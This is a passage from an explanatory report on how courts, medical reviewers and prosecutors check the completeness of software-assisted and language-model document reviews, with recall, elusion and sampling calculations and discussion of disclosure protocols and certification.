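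Beeler's first reason is harder to fault than her second. The parties had agreed on what they would tell each other about TAR, and the court held them to it. But the agreement did not mention results, and a judge could have read that omission as leaving the question open. Berman and colleagues expect courts to reach different conclusions where the parties have no such agreement, because decisions about disclosure in TAR cases have long been split.

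### Another order and an agreement, the same month

The split was visible within a day. On July 2, a court in the same district ordered disclosure about a TAR review in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Uber. According to Berman and colleagues, the Commission had objected to the scope of Uber's production. The court told Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, because these would show how the company had trained the software.

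That remedy has no direct equivalent when a party uses a language model without training documents. The nearest substitute is the prompt, which may be more useful because it puts the lawyers' reading of a request into words, whereas a classifier is trained on thousands of their decisions. An opponent who read the prompt might see that the lawyers had excluded a type of document that the request covered. A recall figure cannot reveal this if the same lawyers judged the sample.

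Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to label prompts as attorney work product and to avoid disclosing them. They point out that written guidance for human reviewers is generally protected, and that a prompt serves the same purpose. It is not yet clear whether courts will agree. Withholding prompts would protect a lawyer's strategy but hide the most direct evidence of a narrow reading of the document request.

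The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, again in the Northern District of California, agreed to share their prompts. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered their protocol on July 7. As eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports, a party that uses AI review must disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs;
- any culling before the AI review, and any types of document that the model will not process, such as images or badly scanned pages;
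- every prompt, with any later change marked up and sent within three business days;
- how it validated the result, including a random sample of the documents that the AI excluded.

The sample must estimate the elusion rate, the share of excluded documents that are responsive, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and the parties expect that rate to be no more than 3%. Minerva26 adds that a party that uses search terms before the AI review must compare the results with and without them and let the requesting party sample the documents the terms excluded.

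These terms cover most of what the plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not get, and disclosing prompt changes would make it harder to tune a prompt quietly. But the 3% figure is a weak standard. In a population the size of LinkedIn's, a review that correctly accepted 20,000 documents could leave 3% of the rest responsive and still have recall of 78%. One that correctly accepted only 5,000 could have the same elusion rate and recall of 46%. The parties would also need to sample about 2,400 documents if they planned for the worst case, but only about 280 if they planned for an elusion rate of 3%.

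Illman was entering terms that the parties had agreed on, whereas Beeler was deciding what to impose on a party that objected. Minerva26 nevertheless presents the two cases as opposite approaches by judges in the same district, one treating AI review as TAR and the other as a separate category. Beeler's order suggests that requesting parties should negotiate for the figures at the start of a case, as Minerva26 and several law firms recommend. *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) calls the ruling welcome guidance.

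Negotiation helps most when each side has many documents and wants the same information from the other. A group of subscribers suing a large company has few files, so it can't offer much in return for the company's prompts and error rates. If the company declines to share them, the subscribers have to persuade a judge to order disclosure at the start, before either side has produced documents that could be deficient.

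## Use of the same checks outside civil lawsuits

Medical researchers and prosecutors also search large collections with software that learns from people's decisions, and they too may leave much of the material unread. They can learn something about what they missed by sampling, but how much they can learn depends on conditions that civil lawsuits usually meet and other settings may not.

### What makes sampling work in a lawsuit

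Six conditions help a random sample show that a document review was good enough:

- The collection is fixed. Lawyers gather the files before they sample them, so every document has a known chance of selection.
- A person can judge one item at a time. A lawyer who knows the case can usually read an email and decide whether it is responsive without reading the rest of the collection.
- A sample can reveal the errors. Reviews of large collections tend to miss documents by the hundred or the thousand, so a sample of the discard pile will usually contain some of them.
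- An opponent has a reason to object. The requesting party wants the missing documents and can complain to a judge.
- Somebody signs for the work and risks a penalty, as a lawyer does under Rule 26(g).
- The people who rely on the result can accept omissions. Courts have often treated recall of 70% to 80% as reasonable, so a review may miss a fifth of the responsive documents or more.

Few lawsuits fully meet all six conditions. Reviewers disagree about individual documents, and the plaintiffs in *Schulte* had a reason to object but no figures to support an objection. A setting that lacks one condition may have a substitute for it.

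### Screening studies for medical reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and often combines the results into one estimate. Researchers search databases for records that might be relevant, then screen them by reading the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to examine in full. In most reviews two people screen every record independently, according to *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024). Software can rank the records and learn from each decision, as in TAR 2.0, and the researchers then have to decide when to stop reading.

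Screening meets the first two conditions fairly well. The search results are a fixed collection unless the researchers keep updating the review, and a person can judge most records separately. But researchers tolerate far fewer omissions than courts do, because leaving out studies can bias the combined estimate. The usual benchmark for software-assisted screening is at least 95% recall, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a 2025 survey of published reviews.

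Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a test for this stricter target. Reviewers first read records in the order the software suggests. When relevant records become scarce, they switch to drawing random records from the unread pile. They then calculate K, the smallest number of relevant records that could have been in the pile when the random draws began if recall is still below the target:

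K = (relevant records found so far ÷ target recall) − relevant records found before the random draws + 1, rounded down

Finally, they calculate the probability of drawing so few relevant records if the pile had held K of them. They use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a finite pile without replacement. If the probability is below 5%, they can stop.

Suppose a search returns 20,000 records, and reviewers have found 480 relevant ones by reading the 6,000 that the software ranked highest. Recall is below 95% if at least 26 relevant records remain among the other 14,000. The reviewers can stop once they have drawn about 1,520 of those at random without finding a relevant one. If they find one, they need to draw about 2,300 in total. For a recall target of 80%, a random sample of about 340 with no relevant records would be enough.

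The stricter target also makes it harder for a good screening to pass. If only ten relevant records remained, recall would already be 98%, but the reviewers would still have a 68% chance of finding at least one of them in their first 1,520 draws and having to continue. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests on completed reviews, the method saved an average of 17% of the reading. That is modest compared with what lawyers expect from TAR, and most of the difference comes from the target.

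In a simulation of six scenarios, the method performed as designed, stopping before the target in about 5% of trials. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also showed that counting down from an opening sample's estimate works badly with a 95% target. With 500 relevant records among 20,000 and an opening sample of 1,000, reviewers would stop too early 48% of the time, and another 29% of the time the estimate would be so high that they would read everything.

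### How researchers stop in practice

Many researchers use simpler rules, such as stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Callaghan and colleagues cite an experiment that ran this rule 100 times on each of several reviews. In the worst 5% of runs, recall was 53% or lower, and the most common work saving was zero. *When to stop reviewing* reports that none of three rules tested for ASReview, a screening program, worked reliably on all five sets of records.

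The 2025 survey found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. In 57 of them, the researchers did not report how they had decided when to stop reading records, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations. A reader of the other reviews could not tell whether the software had missed 2% of the relevant studies or 40%.

A medical review has no requesting party to complain about this. But its records come from databases that other researchers can search, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search and the screening, which a requesting party can never do with its opponent's files. This could partly make up for the lack of an opponent, but only if the researchers report their search, software and stopping rule, and someone is willing to do the work again.

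The organizations that set standards for these reviews have focused on reporting and responsibility. As of 2024, the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that publishes medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early (Callaghan et al., 2024). In 2025, Cochrane and three similar organizations issued *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025), which calls for human oversight and for full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgments. It also supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). In a presentation on RAISE, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, said that researchers remain ultimately responsible for their work, and that acceptable performance depends on the effect of an error and the amount of human oversight.

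This resembles the signing lawyer's duty under Rule 26(g), but without a judge who can impose a sanction. The organizations also had not agreed on how accurate the software must be. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) gives this uncertainty as the reason for its survey of 92 people.

### Language models as screeners

Researchers have also tested language models that screen records by following written instructions. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a test of GPT-4o on a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure. The researchers refined their prompts on 1,045 records, then applied them to the other 11,939 and to two later updates. Lawyers who tune a prompt need to take the same precaution of testing it on documents they didn't use to write it.

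The model found every study that people included after reading the full text. Measured against the records that people had let through at the title and abstract stage, its recall ranged from 58% to 100%. The lower figures may partly reflect human error, since *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns that screeners at this stage get tired and include too much. Medical researchers can check an abstract decision against the full text, so they have a better standard of correctness than most lawyers do.

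*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. Recall at the abstract stage was 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 77% to 89% for Qwen 2.5. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies. In a review with 20, missing one study lowers recall to 95%, and missing two lowers it to 90%.

Tests with so few relevant studies cannot show that a model will meet a 95% target on the next review. A model with a true recall of 95% would have about a 36% chance of finding all 20 studies in such a test. To be 95% confident that true recall is at least 95%, researchers would need to see the model find 59 out of 59 relevant studies. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but uses only 165 articles, more than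 a third of which would have to be relevant to provide 59. Researchers who use a model on a new review therefore still need to sample the articles it rejected.

### Why a sample cannot certify the written review

Screening consists of thousands of separate decisions of the same kind. Each is right or wrong, and a mistake in one does not change the others, so the error rate in a random sample is a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The written review that follows is different because its conclusion depends on how the studies fit together.

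Suppose a drug has been tested in 20 trials. Nineteen have 100 patients each and show that the drug prevents four strokes per 100 patients. The last has 8,000 patients and shows no effect. A screening that misses only the last trial has 95% recall, but the review's estimate will be four strokes prevented per 100 patients. If the researchers include all 20 trials and weight them by number of patients, the estimate is less than one.

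In Fletcher and Stevenson's experiments, by contrast, a rule that missed most of the relevant studies usually led to the same conclusion as the full evidence. Recall alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a review's conclusion is right. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* proposes checking how much stopping early would have changed the combined estimate, but researchers can make that comparison only after screening everything.

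Some parts of the written review can be checked item by item. If a language model drafted the text, a researcher could sample 100 of its citations and check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. She could do the same with the numbers the model copied from the trials. These samples would estimate the error rates, but one wrong number from the 8,000-patient trial could change the conclusion even if all the others were right.

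Sampling also cannot detect an omission from the text. In screening, a researcher can sample the records that the software rejected. But if a draft leaves out a warning that most of the trials excluded elderly patients, there is no collection of omitted warnings to sample. She can find the omission only by knowing the evidence well enough to expect the warning. Sampling cannot check the choice of which trials to trust either, because a reader has to judge that choice as a whole. An expert therefore has to assess the synthesis, even if a sample supports a claim about how complete the screening was.

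### Evidence that helps the defense

Prosecutors in the United States must give the defense any material evidence in their possession that points to innocence or undermines a prosecution witness. The rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which prosecutors had concealed another man's confession from a defendant who was sentenced to death for murder. As in civil discovery, one side searches its own files for documents that may damage its case.

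Prosecutors regularly use TAR to sort large collections of digital evidence but have almost no guidance on how to use it to find Brady evidence, according to Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Suppression*. Neither the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors nor a 2012 protocol on electronic discovery in federal criminal cases mentions TAR. A 2015 guide for judges accepts that lawyers must be able to rely on review software but does not discuss its effect on Brady.

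The conditions that help these checks work in civil cases are mostly weak in criminal cases. A prosecutor often cannot judge a document's value from the document alone, because that value depends on what the defense will argue. A hotel receipt looks irrelevant until the defendant says he was in another city that night. Hartline and colleagues cite a study of 386 Brady rulings that found 42% of the violations were unintentional.

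The defense may also be unable to inspect a sample of the documents that the software rejected. For example, federal law lets prosecutors hold back a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified. They must disclose the parts favorable to the defense in time for trial, but they may not want to reveal the rest. Hartline has helped develop protocols that limit how many irrelevant documents a party must show its opponent to prove it classified them correctly, but the party must still disclose some.

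A single piece of evidence can decide a criminal case. Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* describes a murder prosecution in which a prosecutor withheld a video recording and told the jury it did not exist. Prosecutors dropped the charge in December 2025, after the defendant, Ulett, had spent about 11 years in prison. The following month, a federal judge found that prosecutors in a tax case had broken the Brady rule by failing to hand over one email, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tom Goldstein Prosecutors Violated Disclosure Duty, Judge Says* (2026). These cases do not show how often software overlooks such evidence.

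If one decisive document lies in a discard pile of a million, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing it. That chance grows only in proportion to the sample, so a prosecutor would have to read 950,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can still expose a bad search, since finding 30 favorable documents among the 3,000 would clearly show that the search had failed. But a sample with no favorable documents cannot show that the prosecution has met its duty.

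### Searching for the wrong side's evidence

Hartline and colleagues studied the more specific risk that software trained to find evidence of guilt will steer prosecutors away from evidence of innocence. Emails about a crime often share names, dates and code words. Evidence that helps the defense may include an alibi, another suspect and a witness's grudge, which have little in common with each other or with those emails. In that case, the software will find evidence of guilt much more easily, much as a large request can crowd out a small one in a civil review.

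One study simulated TAR 2.0 on artificial data, representing documents as points on a plane with similar documents close together. The software found both incriminating documents and those favorable to the defense when the simulated prosecutor marked both kinds as relevant, but it missed the favorable ones when he marked only incriminating documents, even with data that were easy to classify. If the favorable documents were rare, a search for both kinds at once could still miss all of them, because none appeared in the first random batch. A separate search for favorable documents found them quickly once one had turned up.

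Favorable evidence was harder to find when it consisted of several dissimilar groups. Even a separate search with a simple classifier missed part of it unless the reviewer read many irrelevant documents. More flexible classifiers did better, although one of them also required more reading.

Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run TAR separately for incriminating and favorable evidence, and mark any favorable documents they come across as relevant. They did not test commercial software or real case files, or estimate how often these failures occur. They argue the recommendations are worth adopting anyway because the burden is small.

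This argument is convincing for marking favorable documents, which takes no extra searching. A separate search could take more work than they suggest, because it needs a first example to learn from. If a million files contain 50 favorable documents, a prosecutor would have to read about 20,000 random ones, on average, to find the first. A lawyer who knew what the defendant planned to argue could search for one directly, but prosecutors often don't know this, and defense lawyers may have good reasons not to tell them.

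### Other ways to check a prosecutor's search

Prosecutors can avoid withholding documents that the defense never sees by giving it everything. Most lower courts that have considered such "document dumps" have held that they satisfy Brady, provided the prosecution does not use them to hide evidence and the files are searchable. The defense can then look for what the prosecution's search missed, guided by its own theory of the case, but it also takes on the work of searching. A small defense team may have neither the time nor the software to search millions of files, and a minority of courts have held that prosecutors sometimes have to identify the favorable documents too.

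Some files are off limits to both sides. Officers with a warrant often copy whole hard drives, then separate the files that the warrant covers. In 2003, for example, they copied an accounting firm's drives, which also held the records of many clients who were not suspects. The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, bars the government from searching the leftover files without a new warrant. Courts have not settled whether Brady still applies to those files. An elusion test would require someone to read a random sample of them, and reading them might itself be an illegal search.

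The penalties for failing to disclose are also less dependable than in a civil case. Since 2020, federal judges have had to issue an order in every criminal case reminding prosecutors of their Brady duties, and they can punish prosecutors who violate it. But prosecutors are largely immune from lawsuits over Brady violations, and appeals courts let most convictions stand even after finding misconduct. Most important, if the government holds the only copy of a document, nobody may ever learn that it existed.

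Hartline and colleagues want courts to hold the prosecution responsible for any material favorable evidence it possesses, whether or not anyone on its team knew about it. That would give prosecutors a stronger reason to search well and remove any advantage they might gain from not looking. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help a defendant whose evidence never comes to light. A court could reduce that risk by appointing a neutral lawyer to read a sample of the rejected documents after hearing the defense's theory in confidence. This would catch a search that had missed many favorable documents, but probably not one that had missed a single decisive email.

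### A protocol built on four principles of trust

Others have tried to use e-discovery as a model for checking AI in general. In 2019, the engineering association IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on the responsible use of autonomous systems. It named four conditions for trusting them in legal work: effectiveness, competence, transparency and accountability. Two of the report's contributors, Nicolas Economou and Bruce Hedin, who had helped run the TREC Legal Track, chose document review as the example to show practitioners how to apply these principles.

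The product was The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), which Hedin drafted. The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI policy. Parties can adapt the protocol and submit it to a judge as an agreed order. Each principle has a practical counterpart:

| Principle | What the protocol is meant to provide |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Measurements of how well a review worked, whether people or software did it |
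| Competence | Enough explanation for lawyers without statistical training to run a validation and understand the result |
| Transparency | Disclosure about the review where trust requires it, and only there |
| Accountability | Information that the lawyers responsible for the case can understand and act on |

One appendix of the protocol covers the validation of the review, and another covers documents that the parties excluded beforehand by search term, date or similar criteria. Both combine quantitative and qualitative assessment. They therefore address two of the main gaps in ordinary recall figures, which are the effect of keyword culling and the content of the missed documents. The drafters also tried to limit disputes, having seen producing parties argue about disclosing irrelevant documents and requesting parties struggle to get even basic figures.

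John Facciola, the retired judge who wrote in 2008 that challenges to search terms needed expert evidence, contributed a foreword. He thought that a search done under the protocol would meet the standards for scientific methods in the Federal Rules of Evidence, such as a known error rate and standard testing. He accepted that deciding whether to admit scientific evidence is very different from deciding whether a search was reasonable. A validation sample can give an error rate for one review, but only wider testing can show that the method is generally reliable.

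The four principles could apply to almost any AI system, but the appendices depend on a collection of documents that someone can sample and judge. A hospital applying the protocol to surgery-scheduling software, for example, would have to decide for itself what counted as an error and where to look for errors. For work that has no separate items, the principle of effectiveness covers what to measure but not how to measure it.

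The protocol had no record of use when it appeared. Facciola wrote that lawyers and judges could now use and test it. It was still not the default in April 2025, when the judge in the insulin pricing litigation required the *Broiler Chicken* method. In 2026, the parties in *Cerebras* negotiated their own terms.

### Certifying the tool and checking the result

Grossman and Cormack have argued for checking the tool and its results separately. Ideally, they wrote, a recognized body would set standards for TAR and certify particular tools and validation protocols. A lawyer who used a certified tool properly would have a reasonable chance of success, and could then confirm the result with a certified protocol. Hedin's commentary similarly distinguishes generic tests, such as benchmarks, from local tests of results in a specific case.

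The argument for testing tools first was that the name "TAR" covered products of very different quality. Vendors relabeled their existing search products as TAR and cited the best TREC results in support of them. Lawyers had no independent way to tell which products performed that well.

The two checks complement each other because a validation test sometimes passes an inadequate review. Suppose the test passes 90% of adequate reviews and 20% of inadequate ones. If lawyers use untested tools and 300 of every 1,000 reviews are inadequate, 630 adequate reviews and 60 inadequate ones will pass, so about 9% of the passing reviews will be inadequate. If certification reduced the number of inadequate reviews to 50, only 10 of them would pass, along with 855 adequate ones, and the share would fall to about 1%.

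These numbers are invented, and certification might achieve much less, since TREC scores carried over poorly from one request to the next. A certificate would also need renewing when the vendor changed the software. These are reasons to keep checking each result, but independent tests of the tools can still help a lawyer choosing a product, who has no result to check yet.

No certifier existed when Grossman and Cormack wrote in January 2021. An international standard, ISO/IEC 27050, covered how to carry out e-discovery but not how to measure the software's effectiveness.

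Medical researchers have started to build something similar for stopping rules. Callaghan and colleagues want independent evaluations of each rule across many collections, ranking methods and recall targets, so that the organizations that write guidelines can recommend rules that work. They also want developers to build sound rules into screening software. They drew partly on e-discovery research, and Yang and colleagues in turn included one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rules in their tests of methods for legal review. A researcher could use such a guideline to choose a rule, but she would still need the random sample to check whether it had worked on her own records.
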